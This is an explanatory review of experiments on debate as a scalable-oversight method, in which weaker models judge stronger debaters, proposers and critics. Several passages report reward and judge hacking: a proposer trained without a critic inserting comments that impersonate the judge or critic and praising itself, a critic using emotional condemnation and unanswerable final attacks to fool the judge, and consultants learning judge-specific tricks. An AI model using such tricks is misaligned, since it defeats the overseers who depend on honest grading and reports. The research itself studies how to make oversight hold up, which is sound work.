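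In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters could not adapt. Claude Opus 4.5 followed fixed instructions, and nobody told it what a participant believed or how they had voted. In training, a dishonest debater and its opponent would both be learning, and only a training run can show whether the opponent would keep up.

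## Debates before model judges, without training

Human judges are slow and expensive. A model's judgment often costs only a few cents, so researchers can remove parts of a debate one at a time and rerun the whole test after each change. Carro and colleagues collected about 150 times as many judgments from models as from people. In the experiments below, a weaker model judges stronger ones, and no model is trained on the verdicts.

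### Hidden articles and visible problems

In 2024 a Google DeepMind team compared debate with several alternatives on nine sets of questions, with about 5 million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 acted as debater and consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. All of these models are now outdated.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every type of task. Debate beat a judge working alone mainly when the debaters could supply evidence that the judge lacked, as in the experiments with stories. On questions about an article that only the debaters could read, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but giving the judge the article helped more. On math, logic and science questions, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly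 from debate. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and the other two judges did worse than they had alone.

The team also varied the debate procedure. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did using the debaters' first draft instead of the most persuasive of four. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either had no effect or made the judge less accurate. The researchers suspected that weak judges that did their own reasoning ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

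They then read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about simple logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made its own logical mistake, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A better opponent would not have helped in those cases.

The study also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other must oppose it. Judges in open consultancy accepted the consultant's wrong choices about as readily as its right ones. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Because the model chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the task, open debate did not make judges more accurate overall. On the questions about hidden articles, judges were less accurate in open debate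 than in open consultancy.

### A critic that may agree

A critic that must always object will also object to correct answers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. The post covers eight combinations of models and tasks. Their earlier preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, covers five of the eight in more detail, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows examples of one colored grid turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

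The judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct, in one of four formats:

1. Answer only: the judge sees the problem and the answer.
2. Consultancy: the proposer also defends its answer in two speeches.
3. Single critique: the judge sees the answer and an opening statement in which the critic agrees or disagrees.
4. Full debate: the proposer and the critic each add two speeches.

Comparing the first format with the third isolates the effect of the critique, and comparing the third with the fourth isolates the effect of the later speeches. In these results, calculated from the published rates, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and criticized, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged. The proposer solved 72 of 119 puzzles and got 47 wrong. The row for a single critique includes one additional puzzle.

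| Format | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19 | 25 | 0.621 |
| Consultancy | 33 | 3 | 0.615 |
| Single critique | 23 | 1 | 0.761 |
| Full debate | 22 | 1 | 0.773 |

Macro-F1 averages the judge's F1 scores for approval and rejection, so it measures how well the judge recognizes both right and wrong answers. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of times the judge gave it correctly, divided by the sum of the times the judge gave it and the times it was the correct verdict. In consultancy, the judge approved 69 right answers and 33 wrong ones, so F1 for approval is 2 × 69 / (102 + 72) = 0.79. It rejected 14 wrong answers and 3 right ones, so F1 for rejection is 2 × 14 / (17 + 47) = 0.44. A judge that approved everything would be right 61 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.38.

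The proposer's speeches helped the judge recognize right answers but also led it to approve 14 more wrong ones. With a critic, the judge recognized right answers just as well and approved far fewer wrong ones. According to the preprint, mistaken approvals are the more harmful error in training because they reward bad answers, whereas mistaken rejections only withhold a reward.

### When the critic helped

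The preprint's five pairs fall into two groups. The gain is the difference in macro-F1 between full debate and consultancy, in points out of 100. The last column gives, for consultancy and then for debate, the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing a program on an example.

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain | Judge checks |
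|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The researchers identified two conditions for debate to help, one of which is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is with the answer alone. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing from debate, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this did not predict which pairs would gain.

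Second, the judge must treat a critique as a claim to check. In one programming task, the right output for the input 0 was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic identified that input as the failing case, but the gpt-oss judge replied that the program handled 0 separately, which it did not, and approved it with 99 percent confidence. In another task, a program accepted any total of at least n, although the smallest possible total was 2n − 1. When the critic pointed this out, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked out this minimum itself and tested a case that neither debater had used.

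The experiment had only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot show whether each condition matters separately. Another model, Claude Opus, read the verdicts to determine how often judges checked, and nobody compared a sample of its ratings with human ones. But a few misread verdicts could not explain the drop from 82 to 31 percent.

It is less clear that checking made the successful judges accurate. In the three pairs that gained, the critic's own opinion was wrong on about 11, 9 and 22 percent of problems, and the judge's verdict after the debate was wrong on 12, 8 and 19 percent. An overseer who ignored the judge and believed the critic would have done about as well. Elasky and colleagues conceded in the later post that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. They found that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified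 correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong, although the problems the critic got wrong were probably harder.

The judge therefore added little here, but nobody had given these critics a reason to mislead it. In a real oversight scheme, the critic may be as untrustworthy as the proposer. If the judge accepts whatever the critic says, the scheme's safety depends on the critic's honesty.

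A better judge also made the critic less useful. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B and gave it the same transcripts (macro-F1):

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without a critic. This resembles the image games, where training the judge made the opponent nearly redundant. The gain also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and look for a failing example, and the judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs as a result. A simpler prompt improved consultancy more than debate, which reduced the weaker judge's gain to 7.3 points. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the gain was 1.9 points and not statistically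 significant.

### Without the rebuttals

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening had almost no effect on the pairs that benefited from debate. For the Opus pair, it lowered macro-F1 by 1.2 points. In the preprint's three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without these speeches on 94 to 99 percent of problems. For the larger Qwen pair, a single critique cost about 2 cents per problem and a full debate cost about 6 cents, not counting the proposer's original answer.

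With the weaker Qwen pair, by contrast, the later speeches changed 104 of the judge's rejections to approvals and 28 of its approvals to rejections. These changes were no more often right than wrong, and macro-F1 did not improve.

The later post adds mathematics. The preprint had left it out because a correct final number can hide bad reasoning. In one pilot debate, the proposer gave the right answer but never justified its central step, and the critic accepted the step without checking it. After improving some of the answer keys, the researchers tested three model pairs on 721 to 745 problems each. The results, in macro-F1, were:

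| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes for debate because it beats consultancy. But the gpt-oss judge does at least as well with the bare answer as with debate. Its apparent gain of 6.4 points from debate arose because consultancy made the judge worse. For the larger Qwen pair, full debate beats consultancy by 15.5 points but the bare answer by only 4.9. Debate clearly beats both alternatives in only four of the eight combinations, this one and the three from the preprint.

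Errors in an answer key can also reverse a result. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90 percent of wrong programs after debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. The group traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates including the first and last day, so January 1 to 10 should give ten dates, but the test was written for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's approval was counted as a mistake.

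### Is this still a debate?

In the discussion under the post, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, raised two objections. The first was that macro-F1 might favor debate because judges score higher on it when they approve and reject in more balanced proportions. Suppose half of all answers are right and two judges guess at random, one approving half of the answers and the other 90 percent. Both judges are right half the time, but the first has a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second about 0.40. A format could therefore raise macro-F1 just by making judges less inclined to approve answers.

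The researchers calculated that, on code with the larger Qwen pair, random guessing at the judge's actual approval rates would have produced a macro-F1 of 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a gap of one point compared with the 14 they had measured. They also used Youden's J, which is the share of right answers approved plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1, so random guessing scores zero. By this measure, debate still beat consultancy significantly in the five successful combinations. The gains in accuracy were smaller: 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, about 11 for each of the two pairs on puzzles, and 2.5 and 5.0 for the two successful pairs on math. The reanalysis answers the objection, although some of the gains look larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

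Michael's second objection was that a critic free to agree with the proposer is not an opponent. He called the format "a scaffolded grader" and argued that scalable oversight needs tests of the adversarial case. The researchers agreed that their debate was not adversarial. For training, they proposed a reward that makes one side gain and the other lose when they disagree. If they agree, both lose if the answer is wrong, and neither receives anything if it is right. They planned to test this as well as the usual zero-sum game.

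These experiments show that a second opinion from a capable model can help a weaker one grade answers, but not that the prospect of refutation keeps a proposer honest, because neither model had anything to gain from winning. However, a critic that always has to attack creates its own problem, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Rewarding models for persuading the judge may not reward them for helping it find the truth, so the paper proposes that the models work together to resolve their disagreement.

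In all of these pairs, the proposer and the critic were the same model and the judge came from the same company, so they may share blind spots. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) argues mathematically that the advantage of debate depends on how much the debaters' knowledge differs, and that with identical training data debate reduces to something like ordinary RLAIF. The gains measured here do not contradict this, since they came from the critic being stronger than the judge. Using a critic from another company, which might raise different objections, would test whether shared blind spots matter.

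### Optimizing one player at a time

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, studied what happens when the players select whatever works best on the judge. They built a tree of possible debates for each problem:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions.
2. It writes 50 critiques of each solution, under instructions never to concede that the solution is right.
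3. It writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, again without conceding.
4. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, reads each debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

With rebuttals, the tree has 50,000 branches and costs about $500 per problem. But once the tree is complete, the researchers can calculate how stronger or weaker players would have behaved without generating anything new. If the proposer uses best-of-n on a pool of N solutions, with repeats allowed, it chooses the solution ranked r from the bottom with probability

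(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that none of the draws ranks above this solution, and the second is the probability that they all rank below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution wins about 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a single draw. The same formula with the ranking reversed describes a critic that looks for the lowest-scoring critique.

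An invented example shows how a stronger critic could help. Suppose a correct program scores 0.6 after every critique, while a wrong program scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 after four different critiques, because only the last one exposes the bug. If the critic picks one critique at random, the wrong program averages 0.65 and outscores the correct one. If the critic draws two independently and uses the more damaging one, the wrong program's average falls to about 0.48, below the correct program's 0.6.

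Gould and colleagues used 28 problems of three kinds: programming tasks, grid puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They measured how often the selected solution was correct. Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On code, the judge approved more solutions but fewer of them were correct, a failure called judge hacking. Adding a critic countered this on code and on the Lean proofs, lowering the approval rate and raising accuracy.

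Making the critic stronger, by using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a typical one, had no detectable effect on the proposer's average accuracy. A stronger critic may still help. As selection gets heavier, fewer samples determine the result, and the estimates become too noisy to show a small benefit. The benefit may also appear only when the proposer searches hard enough to fool an ordinary critic.

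The results also varied between problems, which the average doesn't show. On five of the ten programming problems, the stronger critic helped because it found inputs that made the program fail. On another problem, the stronger critic made the result worse because even the best critiques contained no working counterexample.

One of the five successes also shows that the judge may be checking very little. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point on a star with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed a formula from a single example. For N = 2 and M = 1, the formula gives 6. The judge's score was 0.59 with a critique that found no counterexample, but fell to zero with one that said the correct value was 4. The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one end of a three-point line and crossing to the other end takes four more on average. The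 critic was right that the formula fails for this input, but it miscalculated the correct value.

Adding a rebuttal improved the answers on code and puzzles but made them worse on Lean. When the critic could agree, by contrast, the later speeches hardly mattered. One possible reason for the difference is that a critic forbidden to concede also attacks correct solutions, so the proposer needs a chance to answer. The critics also had no private space to reason, and they often raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real flaw, which made the judge suspicious of the critics.

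Gould and colleagues picked problems that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5 but at most 60 percent of attempts. They saw similar trends when they repeated the test on 30 problems chosen more randomly, and results were broadly similar with other debaters and judges. But 28 problems are too few for firm conclusions about three kinds of task. The method also selects separately for each problem, so it cannot show whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge on every problem.

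### More thinking and more samples

To test whether debate helped only by using more computation, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer work without a critic and use as many thinking tokens (word fragments) as the longest debate had. The proposer's accuracy improved on all three kinds of task. Debate was still better on code and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs, so a developer with a fixed compute budget would have done better there to drop the critic and let the proposer think longer.

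In a separate test on code, the researchers let the judge reason before each verdict and averaged eight verdicts. This made the judge harder to fool when there was no critic. The other results barely changed, so the critic supplied something that the weak judge could not produce by reasoning longer.

When the critic is not optimized, a solution's score is its average over all 50 critiques, which removes much of the noise in the judge's scores. A follow-up analysis in the discussion under the post separated this effect from that of choosing the most damaging critique. It found that averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging one hardly helped, except on code with rebuttals. Some of the apparent benefit of having an opponent may therefore come from averaging over many critiques.

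Researchers who study multi-agent debate have run into the same problem. In this procedure, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a majority vote, with no separate judge. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compares this procedure with a vote on the models' first answers and finds that voting explains most of the gain. If three models answer and then revise twice, they produce nine answers, so a fair comparison would also include a vote among nine independent answers. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2023 and found that debate did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote among the same number of answers.

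How the models reach a decision can also affect the results. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that voting improved results by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks, while requiring a consensus improved them by 2.8 percent on knowledge questions. An experiment that adds discussion and changes the decision rule at the same time cannot show which of the two helped.

A judge and a critic may still be needed despite these findings. Voting favors the most common answer, which may well be wrong on problems that a model solves in only 5 to 60 percent of attempts. A judge with a good critic can pick a correct answer that appears only a few times among 50. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or grids. Two transit reports that reach the same conclusion may rest on different cost figures, and counting conclusions would not reveal which figures are right.

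## Training runs with and without an opponent

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so the closest test of it is to train one model with an opponent and another without, then compare what each learns.

### Debaters trained to defend assigned answers

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The debater wrote one argument for each of two answers, and neither argument responded to the other. Each argument's reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer. In a second setup, the judge was also trained on the correct answers.

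The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps. This gain came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan tested successive versions of the judge on the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters, and found no strong sign that stronger debaters made any one version more accurate. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67 percent after the same training, so the judge that also saw the debate had not just learned to guess from the wording of the questions. Judge accuracy also depended heavily on whether the honest debater was stronger or weaker than the dishonest one, which supports using self-play to keep the debaters evenly matched.

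*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) kept the judge fixed, so any change in the judge's accuracy had to come from the debaters. The study again used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. The debaters were a version of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained further on human verdicts from earlier experiments. At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it, and the debater learned to prefer the higher-scoring speech. A consultant learned in much the same way, but without an opponent.

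Both models became more persuasive with training. The debater's estimated win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the consultant's rate of convincing the judge rose from 36 to about 50 percent. The judge became 4 points more accurate as the debater improved, but its accuracy did not change as the consultant improved.

The two models had learned different ways to persuade. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant quoted about 70 percent fewer, though the amount varied so much that the drop was barely significant, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the speeches. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98),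 but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant had apparently begun to hack the judge by learning tricks that worked mainly on the original one.

### How much two separate speeches supply

Single consultancy differs from debate in several ways at once, so Arnesen and colleagues added two formats in between. These are the judge's accuracies, averaged over all stages of training:

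| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, neither written in response to the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches, the second written after seeing the opponent's first | 77% |

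An invented example shows how averaging can help. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 after a consultant argues for it, and gives the wrong answer 0.6 after a consultant argues for that, leaving 0.4 for the right answer. In single consultancy the judge is right only in the first case. But the right answer's average probability is (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55, so the averaged verdict is right. Averaging works here because the judge, though too easily persuaded, is persuaded slightly more by the argument for the right answer.

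Seven of the nine points by which debate beats single consultancy therefore remain when neither side sees what the other wrote. The other two points may not come from refutation either, because the debate speeches came from a model trained to debate and the others from a model trained for single consultancy. The judge was as accurate with one-turn debates, in which neither side can refute the other, as with two-turn debates. As in the earlier experiments with stories, the judge seems to have benefited mostly from seeing the evidence on both sides.

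An opponent can matter more during training than during a test. Removing the exchange between trained models lowered the judge's accuracy only slightly, whereas a model trained without an opponent never became more useful to the judge. Finding out whether the opponent has to respond or only be present would require training models for double consultancy. Radhakrishnan's runs come close to this. The debaters competed without seeing each other's arguments, and stronger debaters did not clearly help the judge. But the models and training methods differed too much for a firm comparison.

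Both experiments also assigned the answers, so they could not show whether training makes a model answer more truthfully.

### A proposer trained with and without a critic

In the experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, the proposer chooses its own answer. They gave it problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high school competition whose answers are single numbers, and compared three formats:

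- A: Alice, the proposer, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- AB: Bob, the critic, reads the solution and criticizes it before the judge decides.
- ABA: Alice also answers Bob's criticism.

One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and could reason privately before writing in each. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved about 67 percent of the validation problems, which the players did not train on. The proposer began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

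Kenton and colleagues explain that the finished system keeps only Alice's first response, so Bob may exaggerate or even lie as long as his presence improves her solutions.

The highest accuracies on the validation problems were:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic (A) | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge, with a critic (AB) | 74.74% | 4 |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.30% | 1 |

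The share of the gap to RLVR that the critic closed is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less certain than the improvement because it depends on a single RLVR run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would have been 37. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

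The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. The researchers could find the peak only because they had the right answers. A developer training a model to write transit reports without such answers would see the reward rise but couldn't tell when to stop.

To measure reward hacking, they tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge approves, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

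(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 65 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 75 percent of the time, and the coefficient is 0.34. If it later approves 69 right solutions and 28 wrong ones, its verdicts are still correct 71 percent of the time, but the coefficient drops to 0.14 because the judge now approves almost everything. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

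### What the lone proposer learned

When trained without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving Bob. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. About 90 percent of her solutions contained impersonation after 30 percent of the training, and nearly all did after 60 percent. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

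In one problem, a boss adds nine letters, one at a time, to the top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types whichever letter is on top and has typed the eighth by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Any of the first seven letters may still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and Alice stopped there. She had assumed that the ninth letter would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first. But the secretary may already have typed it, or may type it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for the ninth, so the total is 704.

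Much of Alice's solution is self-praise, including the remark "Bob can't find flaws," though Bob wasn't part of that run. The judge repeated her argument and approved it.

When a real Bob took part, Alice did not develop the same habits, although she still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob sometimes caught real errors, as debate's proposers had hoped. In one problem, Alice calculated a minimum from a value that no positive numbers can produce. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against her. Another time, he claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, and the judge checked and rejected the claim. He also quibbled about the wording of problems and demanded in bold capitals that the judge reject Alice's work.

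Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, RLVR produced a wide gap between the reward on the training problems and on new ones. The gap grew much less with the judge and no critic. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. If so, a model could learn to cheat widely from even a small number of problems on which cheating is rewarded.

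The experiment measured final answers and did not test whether the trained models were less deceptive on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to help with alignment mainly by preventing faulty rewards from teaching a model that cheating works. They also caution that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win, so debate training depends on starting with models that do not already collude.

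### The critic or slower learning

Debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch for Alice's solutions, and slower learning alone could delay reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues give both settings as reasons why debate took longer to peak, which implies that the baseline had neither. They report no run without a critic under the same settings.

If training speed were exactly proportional to the learning rate, the debate run, with a quarter of the baseline's rate, would end where the baseline was after 25 percent of its training, shortly before impersonation reached 90 percent. The smaller share of each batch could delay hacking further.

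However, if the debate runs were only a slowed-down copy of the baseline, they should still have been changing at the end, and they had largely settled. Kenton and colleagues pitted versions of Alice and Bob from different points in one debate run against each other. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40 percent, after which neither made consistent progress. Accuracy leveled off at about the same time and stayed near its peak. The run showed no clear sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues had worried about, in which honest players forget how to expose lies.

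This makes it unlikely that slower learning explains the whole result. But a lower learning rate can also change the outcome of training, including peak accuracy. The advantage is only 2 points, so it could change considerably if the baseline used the same learning rate and number of training examples.

### Removing other parts of the debate

Kenton and colleagues also tried several other changes, some only in preliminary runs:

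| Change | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No word limit for Bob | Bob won almost every exchange and accuracy collapsed | Preliminary |
| Bob does not learn | No better than having no critic, or worse | Preliminary |
| Draws allowed | No better than having no critic, or worse | Preliminary |
| No rebuttal, normal judge | No loss | Preliminary |
| No rebuttal, weakened judge | Judge and proposer both did worse | Main experiments |

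The word limit applied only to what the judge could read, so Bob could still reason at length in private. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, but with 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. They recognize that the limit, which prevents hacking, may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

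Bob's reward affected his behavior much more than his instructions did. The usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. At first he often did, but he earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, and by the end of training he rarely conceded. Training with a second prompt, which told him to attack from the start, produced the same behavior. Critics allowed to agree with the proposer worked well without training, but a critic trained on the usual debate reward may soon stop agreeing. Allowing draws might have prevented this, but it gave no benefit in the preliminary runs.

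To test the rebuttal, the researchers weakened the judge by preventing private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts were then most reliable with a rebuttal (ABA), less reliable with only a critique (AB), and least reliable with neither. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, she was almost as accurate under the weakened judge as she was under the normal judge without it. But the formats also differed in how much they trained Alice's solutions. One turn was chosen at random for training, so about half of the batch went to her solutions in AB but only a third in ABA.

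The debates before the weakened judge were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with bold type and accusations. Her rebuttal still seems to have directed the judge back to the mathematics. In another test with this judge, the researchers told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict every time. The judge performed worse, but Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as with an ordinary Bob, so she did not need an honest critic to improve.

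Another experiment rewarded Bob when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether or not that meant attacking Alice, but he improved only slowly. When rewarded instead for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. Bob could learn to recognize a wrong answer but had trouble convincing this judge, perhaps because its verdicts were noisy or because it rarely changed them.

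Two substitutes for the critic also failed. In the first, the judge picked the better of two solutions by Alice, and she learned to hack the judge faster than in the ordinary baseline. Double consultancy had given the judge much of the benefit of debate by showing it two sides together, but the second side there brought quotations from a story hidden from the judge. Alice's second solution gave the judge no information that it could not have worked out from the problem. The other substitute had Alice write in short numbered steps, with nobody directing the judge to the faulty one. This lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

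### When the critic hacks the judge

Another team trained debaters on mathematics problems in 2026, and the critic learned to fool the judge. The debaters were Qwen3-30B models, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. As in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer chose an answer and a critic attacked it. With the weaker judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose most with RLVR, less with debate, and least without a critic. With a stronger judge, the differences disappeared.

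The critic learned to use emotional language to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate. In the longer format, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

The proposer could still improve because the team sampled eight debates per problem and compared each proposal's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the judge at first approves 60 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, but under the critic's influence comes to approve only 15 and 5 percent. Although the judge has become much less reliable, right answers still earn more than average and wrong ones less. If the critic wins every time, right and wrong answers earn the same and the proposer has nothing to learn from. Something like this may explain why accuracy collapsed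 when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit, since Bob then won on almost every problem.

A critic can therefore make the judge's verdicts worse without ruining the proposer, at least for a while. This would be acceptable if a developer kept only the proposer's answers, but not if the developer also used the judge's verdicts to decide whether to release a model or trust a report.

The team based its main comparison on one training run per format and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. It also acknowledged that it had not run enough ablations to show that each piece of debate helps. Kenton and colleagues point out another difference, that the Qwen models had nearly mastered their problems before training began. The team appears to have compensated by limiting the models' reasoning to 768 tokens, so some of the gain in accuracy might come from learning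 to work within that limit.

### A protocol that the models did not learn

Guan and Hou tried to use reinforcement learning to train models for prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. They mainly used 1-billion-parameter Llama models, which debated claims about QuALITY stories. A stronger commercial model stood in for the human and checked the last subclaim several times.

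Bob, the estimator, learned from the checking model's labels. His penalty was the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is his estimate and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25, whether the subclaim is true or false. Bob's penalty fluctuated throughout training without clearly improving. In a sample debate from a larger model, his estimates stayed near 0.5, and Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim she was supposed to prove.

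Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that Alice changed too little in training to have learned to exploit anyone, although the paper concludes that the agents adopted degenerate strategies or exploited weaknesses in the estimator. With the smallest model, Alice was updated only once every five rounds, for at most 100 rounds, and a measure of how far she had moved from her original behavior stayed almost flat. Her average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not show clear progress either, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

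The researchers attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and do not think it refutes the protocol. They did not create arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they could not test the protocol's defense against them. The result mainly concerns the first claim in the safety case for debate, that training makes the agent good at the game.

### Does the critic have to keep learning?

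Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train together with the proposer, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. Gould and colleagues had found that optimizing the critic added little. The two results conflict less than they seem, because the experiments put very different pressure on the proposer.

Gould and colleagues only selected among an unchanged model's solutions, whereas reinforcement learning made impersonation almost universal. A frozen critic and judge together form a fixed source of reward. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent the source is. A critic that keeps learning can change its attacks when Alice finds an argument they don't answer.

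The tasks and starting models also differed. Gould and colleagues used an experienced model on code, grid puzzles and formal proofs, where a critic can often point to a specific failing input or step. Kenton and colleagues started with a model that was slightly worse at the problems than its judge, so Bob may have needed training just to find mistakes. A frozen copy of such a model would be a poor critic from the start, even if Alice never learned to exploit it.

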